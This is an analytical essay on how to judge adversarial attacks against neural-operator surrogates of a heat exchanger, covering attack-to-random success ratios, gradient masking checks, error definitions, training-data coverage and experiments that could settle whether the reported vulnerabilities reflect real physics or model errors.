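The ratio is infinite when no random perturbation succeeds, as on NOMAD at k = 1 and k = 3. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both counts. At k = 3 this gives 70.5/0.5 = 141, but adding 0.1 instead gives 70.1/0.1 = 701, so the result depends mostly on the constant added.

A lower bound on the ratio is more useful, and the tester gets it by dividing the lower limit for the attack rate by the upper limit for the random rate. For a combined confidence of at least 95%, each limit needs 97.5% confidence, which raises the constant in the rule of three from 3 to 3.7. With no failures in 310 inputs, the random rate could then be as high as 1.2%. The lower limits for the attack rate are 5.6% at k = 1 and 18.3% at k = 3, so the ratios are at least 4.7 and 15. The true ratio at k = 1 could therefore be below the 7 that Roy and colleagues report for POD-DeepONet at k = 5, even though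 the observed ratio is infinite.

### What changes the ratio when the vulnerability stays the same

On POD-DeepONet, the ratio falls from 38 at k = 1 to 3.4 at k = 10, even though the attack's success rate rises slightly. The ratio falls because the control hits the one sensitive input more often, so random changes succeed in 27 cases instead of 2. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the approximate intervals for the two ratios, 9 to 153 and 2.1 to 5.4, do not overlap. A reader who saw only the ratios might wrongly conclude that the model had become much harder to attack.

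The number of random draws matters as much. Suppose the control can break only the inputs that the attack breaks, and that these are all equally fragile. The POD-DeepONet result at k = 10 then implies a per-draw success rate of about 0.7% on each of them, and the ratio depends on N as follows:

| Random draws per input | 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-to-random ratio | 144 | 15 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

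If some of these inputs are more fragile than others, the ratio falls more slowly as the
number of random draws, N, increases, but extra draws never raise it. A published ratio therefore means little unless the tester also reports N.

The failure margin has a similar effect. On MIMONet at k = 10, the attack succeeds on 100% of inputs at the 10% margin, 91.7% at 20%, 36.1% at 30% and none at 40%. The ratio is at most 2.7 at the 10% margin, by the earlier estimate from the average random errors, and 56 at the 30% margin. At 40%, random perturbations probably never succeed either, which would leave the ratio undefined.

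The attack can succeed on at most 100% of inputs, so the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the random success rate. The attack on S-DeepONet breaks every input at both k = 5 and k = 10, but the ratio falls from 26 to 11 because the number of failures caused by random perturbations rises from 12 to 27.

In Su and colleagues' one-pixel experiments, the ratio could be at most 2.0 on the all-convolutional network and 6.4 on VGG16, so these limits partly explain the observed ratios of 1.4 and 4.1.

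### Differences, odds ratios, curves and draw counts

The table compares the ratio with two other summaries of the same rates.

| Setting | Attack (%) | Random (%) | Ratio | Difference (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet, k = 1 | 9.4 | 0.3 | 29 | 9.0 | 32 |
| POD-DeepONet, k = 1 | 24.5 | 0.6 | 38 | 23.9 | 50 |
| POD-DeepONet, k = 10 | 29.6 | 8.7 | 3.4 | 20.9 | 4.4 |
| S-DeepONet, k = 3 | 94.5 | 1.0 | 98 | 93.5 | 1,764 |
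| S-DeepONet, k = 10 | 100 | 8.7 | 11 | 91.3 | ∞ |
| All-convolutional network, one pixel | 68.7 | 49.7 | 1.4 | 19.0 | 2.2 |

The difference in rates, which Song and Jung use for their restore excess, is how many more failures per 100 inputs the attack causes than random changes do. It stays finite when random changes never succeed, and for POD-DeepONet it barely changes between k = 1 and k = 10. But it doesn't show how high the random rate is. POD-DeepONet at k = 10 and the all-convolutional network have similar differences, although random changes break about one input in eleven for POD-DeepONet and half for the all-convolutional network.

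The odds of success are the success rate divided by one minus that rate, and the odds ratio divides the attack's odds by the control's. Unlike the plain ratio of rates, it has the same size whether the tester counts inputs that fail or inputs that survive. On S-DeepONet at k = 3, failure is 98 times as common under attack as under random changes, and survival is 18 times as common under random changes as under attack, but the odds ratio is 1,764 either way. However, readers easily mistake the odds ratio for a ratio of rates, and it is infinite if the attack always succeeds or the control never does.

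*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends plotting an attack's success rate against the maximum perturbation size, up to the size at which the attack always succeeds. For a sparse test, this means plotting one curve against k and another against the amplitude bound. Plotting the control on the same axes shows how much larger random perturbations must be to succeed as often as the attack.

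Roy and colleagues tested only one replacement range, but their rates for different k allow a partial comparison. On all four surrogates, ten random changes broke fewer inputs than a single optimised change:

| Surrogate | Random success at k = 10 (%) | Attack success at k = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| NOMAD | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| POD-DeepONet | 8.7 | 24.5 |
| S-DeepONet | 8.7 | 17.1 |

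With 50 draws per input, the control would need more than ten times as many changes as the attack to match the attack's single-input success rate.

A tester can also estimate how many random draws it would take to match the attack's success. Each draw takes one model run, so the tester can compare this number with the number of runs the attack uses. But the estimate is unreliable when the control has few draws per input. For S-DeepONet at k = 3, it is about 15,000 draws per input if all inputs are equally fragile, but if only a few inputs are fragile, no number of draws would match the attack.

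### Ratios near or below one

A ratio near one can mean that the model is fragile or that the attack is weak. If the attack breaks 95% of inputs and the random control breaks 90%, almost any change of that size causes a failure, and the attack's search adds little. If both break 2%, the model may be robust, or the attack may be too weak to find its failures.

A ratio clearly below one points to a fault in the attack. If the attack has at least as many model runs as the control, it could make the same random draws, so it should do worse only by chance.

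The ratio can hide weaknesses in an attack because it averages over the test set. Suppose an attack breaks 60 inputs and the random control breaks 20, including ten that the attack missed. The ratio is 3, even though the attack overlooks failures that random draws can find. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks input by input.

### Random sampling as a check for gradient masking

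A gradient attack can miss harmful perturbations when the model's gradients mislead it, an effect called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Some had steps with no usable derivative, some added randomness at test time, and others involved such long computations that gradients vanished or exploded. By adapting their attacks to these problems, the researchers broke six defences completely and one partly.

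They list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points, finds failures that gradient attacks miss.
- Allowing larger changes does not increase success.

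In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per input, 200 times as many as in the heat-exchanger control. Elsewhere they suggest a few hundred thousand samples on about a hundred inputs. The search starts far from the original input and allows only smaller changes after each success.

If random noise finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, that is strong evidence that the attack needs improvement. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the attack is adequate, because random noise rarely finds adversarial examples in images even when they are close by. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports testing 100,000 random points around each sample that PGD had failed to break and finding no adversarial examples. It concludes from this and the other four checks that its defence does not mask gradients.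 But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that passes all five checks even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from obfuscated gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for measuring masking on a scale instead of treating it as a yes-or-no property.

Another control keeps the gradient attack but replaces its gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) used this control on defences that compress an image to remove adversarial changes before classification. With a large amplitude bound, a 400-step PGD attack defeated every model except Hyperprior. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with noise gave comparable results, so the real gradient had barely helped the attack, and Hyperprior's apparent robustness probably came from gradient masking.

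Gradient-free attacks that learn from the model's outputs are a stricter check than random sampling. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from small random changes to the input. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model tested except the Laplace RFC, and the paper takes this as evidence that only that model masks its gradients. However, SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples per gradient estimate, so it may have been too weak to reveal masking in the others.

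Sparse attacks have the same problem. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, the random search with feedback, on two networks trained against Sparse-PGD. Sparse-PGD left 75 to 84% of images unbroken, while Sparse-RS left 35 to 61%. On these networks, the gradient's predictions for single-pixel changes were negatively correlated with the real effects. Sparse-PGD accepts every gradient-based step, so it has no protection when the gradient is wrong. But Sparse-RS did worse on one ImageNet model with 50 changed pixels, where it left 40.3% of images unbroken, compared with 30.5% for Sparse-PGD.

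In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test the attack on a model that is certain to have adversarial examples. For each test input, they draw random points close to it and others at the edge of the permitted region. They keep the model's internal layers but train a new final layer to separate the two groups, so every point at the edge is an adversarial example. An attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test.

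To measure how hard the test is, they also run a random attack with about as many samples as the real attack makes model queries. If random sampling finds the planted examples just as often, passing the test is weak evidence that the attack is good. For a sparse attack, the planted examples would have to be k-sparse.

### The gradient attack on POD-DeepONet

Roy and colleagues compared their differential evolution attack with PGD on the same surrogates. PGD did worst on POD-DeepONet. The table shows the results for PGD, differential evolution and the random control at the 30% margin.

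| k | PGD success (%) | Differential evolution success (%) | Random success (%) | Average PGD error (%) | Average random error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 34 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 34 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 34 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 34 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 18.1 |

The rates for PGD and differential evolution appear to come from only 50 test inputs, so PGD's 6% is three inputs and differential evolution's 34% is seventeen. Differential evolution is still clearly better, because the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.003 even in the least favourable case, where the two attacks broke entirely different inputs.

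The success rates do not show that PGD is worse than random draws. PGD's rate is higher than the control's at k = 1 and k = 5. At k = 10, PGD broke three of 50 inputs (6%), but the 95% interval is 2.1 to 16.2%, which includes the control's 8.7%. At k = 3, PGD broke none of the 50, but an attack with the control's success rate of 1.9% would have a 38% chance of the same result. The 50 inputs also seem easier to attack than the full test set, on which differential evolution succeeded 24.5 to 29.6% of the time.

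The average errors are more informative, because PGD's average error is lower than the control's at every k. But the control's averages almost certainly use the largest error from 50 draws per input. A single random draw at k = 10 picks the sensitive input about one time in ten and would cause an average error of roughly 1.3%, compared with PGD's 6.1%. PGD is therefore better than one random draw but worse than the best of 50, even though its 100 steps require at least 100 model runs.

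Roy and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to poor gradients that are nearly flat and "piecewise constant". But their effective perturbation dimension and their fairly accurate linear approximation both rely on the same kind of gradient, which suggests that the gradient is informative. At k = 1, using the gradient to pick the most sensitive input and then trying values across that input's range should do nearly as well as differential evolution.

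PGD's settings could explain much of the failure. Standard PGD changes an input by at most the step size per step, so 100 steps of 0.01 can move it at most one standard deviation. On POD-DeepONet, a change of that size to the sensitive input would typically cause an error of about 13%, less than half the margin. Random restarts help only if they begin closer to a harmful value.

PGD may also start without a useful gradient. It tries to increase the distance between the model's prediction and its clean prediction. At the original input, this distance and the gradient of its square are both zero. The gradient stays almost zero if a random start changes only heat-flux values, because these hardly affect POD-DeepONet. The attack would then have little information about which input to change, even though this is clear from the model's own gradients.

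PGD also fails a basic check from Carlini and colleagues, that allowing more change should never reduce an attack's success. Every perturbation permitted at k = 1 is also permitted at k = 3, but on POD-DeepONet PGD succeeds on three inputs at k = 1 and none at k = 3, and the average error it causes nearly halves.

A longer random control would be a quick next step. At 1.5 milliseconds per prediction, 10,000 random draws on each of the 47 inputs that PGD failed to break at k = 10 would take about 12 minutes. If any draw broke an input, that would prove that PGD had missed a successful perturbation, but it wouldn't show whether the gradients or the set-up was the cause. Running PGD with larger steps and a different starting point would help to determine which.

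A random control can also fail to show that a gradient attack is weak. On S-DeepONet, PGD beats the 50-draw control at every k. At k = 3, it succeeds on 6% of inputs, compared with 1.0% for random draws. But differential evolution succeeds on 94%, so PGD missed successful perturbations for at least 44 of the 50 inputs.

On NOMAD, PGD is a stronger attack than differential evolution at most values of k. At k = 10, PGD succeeds on 82% of inputs and differential evolution on 66%. The published ratio of 39 uses only differential evolution, so it probably understates the gap between the best attack and the control. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. By that rule, the combined success rate on these 50 inputs would be at least 82%.

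## What a large gap says about the model

Roy and colleagues call the vulnerabilities of their surrogates "structural". The word can mean at least four things, and a large gap between attack and control supports some of these meanings more strongly than others.

| Meaning of "structural" | What a large gap contributes | What else a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes are rare among random ones | Direct support, for the distribution and number of draws tested | More draws and more test inputs |
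| The search finds something repeatable | Little, if it comes from a single run of the attack | Repeated attacks, replayed perturbations, retrained models |
| A few inputs carry most of the sensitivity | Weak support, because a model with equal sensitivities can also show a gap | Measured sensitivities, a scan of single inputs or mixed controls |
| The model has learned something wrong | None, because an exact copy of the real system can also show a gap | The true output for the altered inputs |

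### Repeated runs and replayed attacks

Roy and colleagues ran the attack five times on each surrogate at each k, with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the success rate was at most 2.8 percentage points. Several of the published values (0.8, 1.0 and 1.6) match what runs on 50 test inputs would give if the outcome changed for only one or two inputs between runs. MIMONet's success rate at k = 10 was 36%. If each input independently had a 36% chance of being broken in each run, the standard deviation would be about 6.8 points. The published figure is 0.8, so the attack probably breaks nearly the same inputs every time.

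This is good evidence that the search is reliable, but the seeds change only the attack's random choices. Roy and colleagues call the vulnerabilities "intrinsic model properties", which is fair for the particular networks they attacked, but the result doesn't show whether another network of the same design would have the same weaknesses. They trained each surrogate from five random starting points to measure its accuracy, but report no attack results for the separate versions. At 30 seconds per attack, repeating the single-input test on four more versions of all four surrogates would take about 41 GPU-hours.

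The results of a second test are harder to explain if the attacks are repeatable. Roy and colleagues took successful attacks from each surrogate and applied them to all four, including the one they came from. A successful attack should succeed again when replayed on its own model. On S-DeepONet, 83% did, but only 12.5% did on MIMONet, 11.8% on POD-DeepONet and 9.1% on NOMAD.

These percentages correspond to 39 of 47 attacks, 1 of 8, 2 of 17 and 1 of 11. The paper labels these attacks as single-input, but the totals match the numbers of successful three-input attacks on 50 test inputs at the 30% margin. If the match isn't a coincidence, all of these attacks had already passed the margin once.

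One possible cause of a large gap is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and is normally disabled afterwards. Roy and colleagues mention "dropout active during attack" when they discuss poor gradients. With dropout on, the same input gives a different output each time, and a search with thousands of model runs would select the runs with the largest errors. The control has only 50 draws and would find far fewer extreme errors, so noise alone could widen the gap. But POD-DeepONet's average error was the same across seeds to three decimal places at k = 3 and above, which would be surprising if dropout were adding that much noise.

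Another possible cause is that the replay used different test inputs. This would explain why the replay rate is high for S-DeepONet, which fails on 94% of inputs at k = 3, and low for the other three, which fail on 16 to 34%. Rerunning each saved perturbation on its original input with dropout off would settle the question in seconds.

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, took successful one-pixel changes from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and applied each change to a different pixel. On ResNet, the change succeeded 3.1% of the time at a random pixel and 31.3% of the time at a neighbouring one. On LeNet, a smaller network, the rates were 4.9% and 33.1%. Position therefore matters, but harmful positions form clusters. Vargas and Su attribute this to receptive fields, the small patches of an image that a convolutional network processes together.

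### Sensitivity and the positions attacked

For S-DeepONet, Roy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the sensitivity to each of the 100 heat-flux values and how often successful attacks changed that value. Both are highest at the last three positions of the profile, which the network's design may explain. S-DeepONet updates an internal state with each value it reads, and only the final state reaches the rest of the network. The influence of early values can fade during later updates, but few updates follow the last values.

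The correlation supports the claim that S-DeepONet's sensitivity is concentrated and that the attack finds the sensitive positions. But a few very large values can dominate a correlation, so 0.99 does not mean that the two rankings agree at all 100 positions. The correlations were only 0.50 on MIMONet and 0.57 on NOMAD. On POD-DeepONet, the correlation was −0.47, because the heat flux has almost no effect on that surrogate and the attack places its spare changes at random.

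Sensitivity and attack frequency are both measured on the same network, so their agreement cannot show whether the real heat exchanger is equally sensitive at those positions.

### Comparing with the clean prediction

A tester can compare the prediction for an altered input with three different references. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) names the resulting kinds of failure for classifiers. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025) defines the corresponding errors for surrogates of physical simulations.

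| Reference for the altered prediction | Name in classification | Sun's symbol |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction for the original input | Prediction change | L₁ |
| The true answer for the original input | Corrupted instance | L₂ |
| The true answer for the altered input | Error region | L₃ |

Suppose a system's output is always ten times its input, and a surrogate reproduces it perfectly. Raising the input from 1 to 1.5 raises the prediction from 10 to 15. L₁ and L₂ are both 5, a relative change of 50%, while L₃ is zero. At a 30% margin, a test based on L₁ would count this correct prediction as a failure.

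For images, the choice of definition often makes no difference. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) notes that the first and third definitions coincide if the altered image still looks the same to people and the classifier was right about the original. Treating them as equivalent is less safe when the changes are larger. In experiments with images from a known generating process, *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) found that larger attacks changed the true label more often. Testers usually lack true labels for altered images, but for a heat exchanger they can run the simulator again to get the correct output.

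Roy and colleagues use L₁. This matters a great deal at k = 1, where all successful attacks on three of the surrogates, and 79% of those on S-DeepONet, change the inlet velocity or temperature, both of which affect the real flow. The replacement values lie well within the training range, and the heat-flux profile doesn't change. The altered input is therefore an ordinary operating condition, much like those in the test set, and there is no particular reason to expect the surrogate to be less accurate on it than on them.

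Two of the paper's results fit this explanation. First, the outputs of all successful single-input attacks passed a check that flags values more than three standard deviations from the clean test outputs. A correct prediction for a different velocity would pass too, though Roy and colleagues treat this result as a dangerous blind spot. Second, MIMONet and NOMAD have different designs, but their average errors under successful single-input attacks differ by at most one percentage point in pressure and in each of the three velocity components. A shared physical response would explain this match more naturally than two separate faults.

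If so, the simulator itself would probably show a large gap at k = 1. An attack on it would change the velocity, while a random draw would pick velocity or temperature only 2 times in 102.

It is less clear how accurate the surrogates are on the scale that the attack uses. Pressure in the training data stays between 98,450 and 102,380 pascals, a range of about 4%, yet the average pressure errors under attack are 53 to 73%. Roy and colleagues probably calculated these errors on outputs rescaled so that every quantity runs from −1 to 1. On that scale, a 73% pressure error is at most about 1,430 pascals, or 1.4% of the actual pressure.

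The surrogates' mean squared validation error of 0.012 to 0.014 must also refer to rescaled outputs. It corresponds to a typical error of about 0.11, which is a relative error of at least 11% because the rescaled outputs do not exceed 1. The often-quoted clean error of 1.3 to 1.5% comes from outputs in physical units. The apparent jump from 1.5% to between 37 and 63% may therefore be between errors measured on two different scales.

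### The theorem on inherited sensitivity

One of Roy and colleagues' own theorems supports the benign explanation. It assumes that, near some input b, the surrogate f is accurate to within ε and its sensitivities are accurate to within Lε, where L is a constant. Let s₁ be the real system's largest sensitivity to any single input. With an amplitude bound a on each change, some single-input change δ then satisfies

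‖f(b + δ) − f(b)‖ ≥ a·s₁ − a·L·ε − (terms of order a²).

As the surrogate improves, ε shrinks and the right-hand side approaches a·s₁, which is roughly how far the real system moves. With s₁ = 10, a = 0.5, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, some change moves the prediction by at least 4.9, if the a² terms are negligible. Under the same assumptions, the prediction is within 0.1 of the true answer both before and after the change.

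Roy and colleagues call this an impossibility result and infer that the vulnerabilities are "intrinsic consequences of faithful operator approximation". The mathematics is sound, but their "vulnerabilities" include correct responses to a real change. Some of the remedies they derive from the theorem, such as lowering the surrogate's sensitivity or accepting less accuracy, would make the surrogate underestimate the heat exchanger's response.

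The theorem is also hard to reconcile with their main explanation, a "sensitivity mismatch" in what the networks learned. Under the theorem's assumptions, a surrogate inherits its sensitivity from the system, so a mismatch would mean that the assumptions don't hold. They are doubtful for these networks anyway, because Roy and colleagues justify them for smooth activation functions, and all four surrogates use ReLU, which is not smooth at zero.

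### Altered inputs and the training data

Roy and colleagues state that every altered input stays within the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training inputs. Their reason is that each replacement value is within one standard deviation of the mean. But limits on individual values define a box, and the convex hull can be a very small part of it.

The heat-flux profiles all have the form q·sin(πz/H), where z is the position along a wall of length H and only the peak q varies, from 8,000 to 20,000 watts per square metre. A weighted average of such curves is another curve of the same shape with a peak in the same range. The hull of the profiles is therefore a line segment in a 100-dimensional space. Changing only one of the 100 values breaks the sine shape and takes the profile outside the hull.

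Near the ends of the wall, the replacement values fall outside the training range for their position. If the 100 points are evenly spaced, the flux at the last three positions never exceeds about 1,270, 630 and 0 watts per square metre in training, while the attack's replacement values start at 6,285. Roy and colleagues list a single mean and standard deviation for all 100 positions, which hides the difference between positions. A simple alarm on each sensor would catch the spikes that the attack on S-DeepONet tends to produce.

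Their argument about multivariate detection has a similar flaw. They say a Mahalanobis distance check, which measures how unusual a combination of values is, would usually pass the altered inputs because each change adds at most 1 to the squared distance. That limit holds only if the inputs are uncorrelated, and the heat-flux values are perfectly correlated, so even a small departure from the sine shape would be extremely unusual by this measure.

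The training profiles may differ from the description. Their published mean is 12,588, but sine profiles with peaks spread evenly from 8,000 to 20,000 would average about 8,900.

The random control also makes heat-flux spikes that leave the hull, so leaving the hull does not explain the gap. At k = 1, 98% of the control's draws change a heat-flux value, and at k = 3 or more, all of them do. But leaving the hull does affect what the attack's success means. Changes to velocity and temperature stay within the range of normal operation, but the real flow also responds to them. Heat-flux spikes are more likely to reveal real model errors, but they give the surrogate a kind of profile it never saw in training.

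### Where S-DeepONet is probably wrong

The three-input attacks on S-DeepONet are the strongest evidence that a surrogate learned something false. Across all margins, about half of the successful attacks change only heat-flux values, and those attacks cause an average error of 43%. Three observations suggest that these changes would barely affect the real flow.

POD-DeepONet barely uses the heat flux, yet its clean error is 1.52%, close to the 1.28 to 1.45% of the other surrogates. The flux must therefore have little influence on the pressure and velocity fields, even though its peak varies by a factor of 2.5 across the data. Three spikes at the end of the wall also add little heat, raising the total by only about 6% for a mid-range profile even at the highest permitted value. A real physical effect should have appeared in all four surrogates, but of the 47 S-DeepONet attacks that Roy and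 colleagues replayed, 39 succeeded again on S-DeepONet and only one to three succeeded on each of the others.

The gap may come from the training data. The 100 flux values always rise and fall together, so a model cannot learn from them how much each one matters. Suppose the true output is c times the peak flux. A linear model can fit this with small weights spread over all 100 values, the largest being about 0.02c near the middle. It can also fit it with a single weight of about 16c on the third value from the end, where the flux is only 6% of its peak. Both models predict the output perfectly for every sine profile, but the second is nearly 800 times as sensitive to its most important input. Testing on more sine profiles would not reveal the difference. The order in which S-DeepONet reads the values may have pushed it towards the second kind of solution.

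### Experiments that would decide

The most direct check is to run the simulator on the altered inputs. At 45 to 90 minutes per simulation, 20 single-input attacks and 20 three-input attacks on S-DeepONet would take 30 to 60 hours on one 16-core processor. If the explanation above is right, the surrogates' predictions will be close to the simulator's results for the single-input attacks, and S-DeepONet's will be far from them for the three-input attacks. A sample of random perturbations should also be simulated, because an unchanged prediction is a failure if the real flow changed.

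Using the simulator inside the search would take far longer, at least 188 days for one test input if the attack used all 6,000 runs allowed at k = 1. Sun could do this because the test problems were standard equations with much faster solvers. In one example with the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the attack raised the distance between surrogate and solver from 34.8 to 263.9. Surrogates can therefore make large real errors under optimised changes. But these changes were not sparse, so the example doesn't measure the gap to a random sparse control.

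Scanning every input individually, at 204 model runs per test input, would test rarity and concentration. On the full test set, the scan takes about two minutes per surrogate and gives a near-complete list of the inputs that can cause a failure alone. A tester could then change each input slightly, one at a time, and compare the surrogate's sensitivities with the simulator's. This takes 103 simulations per operating condition, or 77 to 155 hours. Under Sun's criterion, a surrogate is robust if its sensitivities match the simulator's, whether they are large or small.

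A linear model fitted to the same data would also be a useful baseline. If it shows a similar gap, the gap does not come from anything specific to neural networks. Another useful baseline is a surrogate that takes only velocity, temperature and peak flux. For pure sine profiles, these three numbers contain all the information in the 102 inputs, but a spike cannot change this surrogate's output.

Comparing ordinary training with a trained defence can show whether missing data caused the errors. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam made this comparison in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) for Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional model of fluid motion. Each training method used 600 simulations. Their surrogate reads an initial condition at 64 points, and the attack adds a smooth bump about 20 points wide. They measured the error against the solver's solution for the altered input, which corresponds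 to L₃.

| Training | Clean error (%) | Error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth inputs only | 3.27 | 12.15 |
| 60% of inputs with random bumps | 3.97 | 4.53 |
| Smooth inputs, with a layer that filters the input | 2.59 | 2.64 |
| Bumps placed where attacks succeed | 1.69 | 1.74 |
| Bumps placed where attacks succeed, with the filter | 1.21 | 0.83 |

The ordinary surrogate was clearly wrong under attack. Adding random bumps to the training data, with the correct solution for each, removed 63% of that error. Much of the error therefore came from examples missing from the training data.

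The last row looks odd because the error under attack is lower than the clean error. The attack can choose a bump of height zero, so a perfect search on the same inputs could never reduce the error. Either the two columns come from different test inputs or the search did not maximise the error in the table. The results also come from single runs, and training and testing used the same type of attack.

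Roy, Chakraborty and Alam repeat the claim that near-zero random success rates show that the heat-exchanger vulnerabilities are structural. They add that the true solution depends continuously on the input, so it changes only slightly when the input does. But continuity guarantees a small effect only for a sufficiently small change, and raising the inlet velocity from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second is a 19% increase.

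They suggest applying their defence to the heat exchanger next. Training S-DeepONet on spiked profiles with simulated solutions would test both explanations. If the spikes work because the model has learned something false, this training should stop them from working. If the velocity attacks reflect real physics, an accurate surrogate's prediction should change just as much when the velocity changes.
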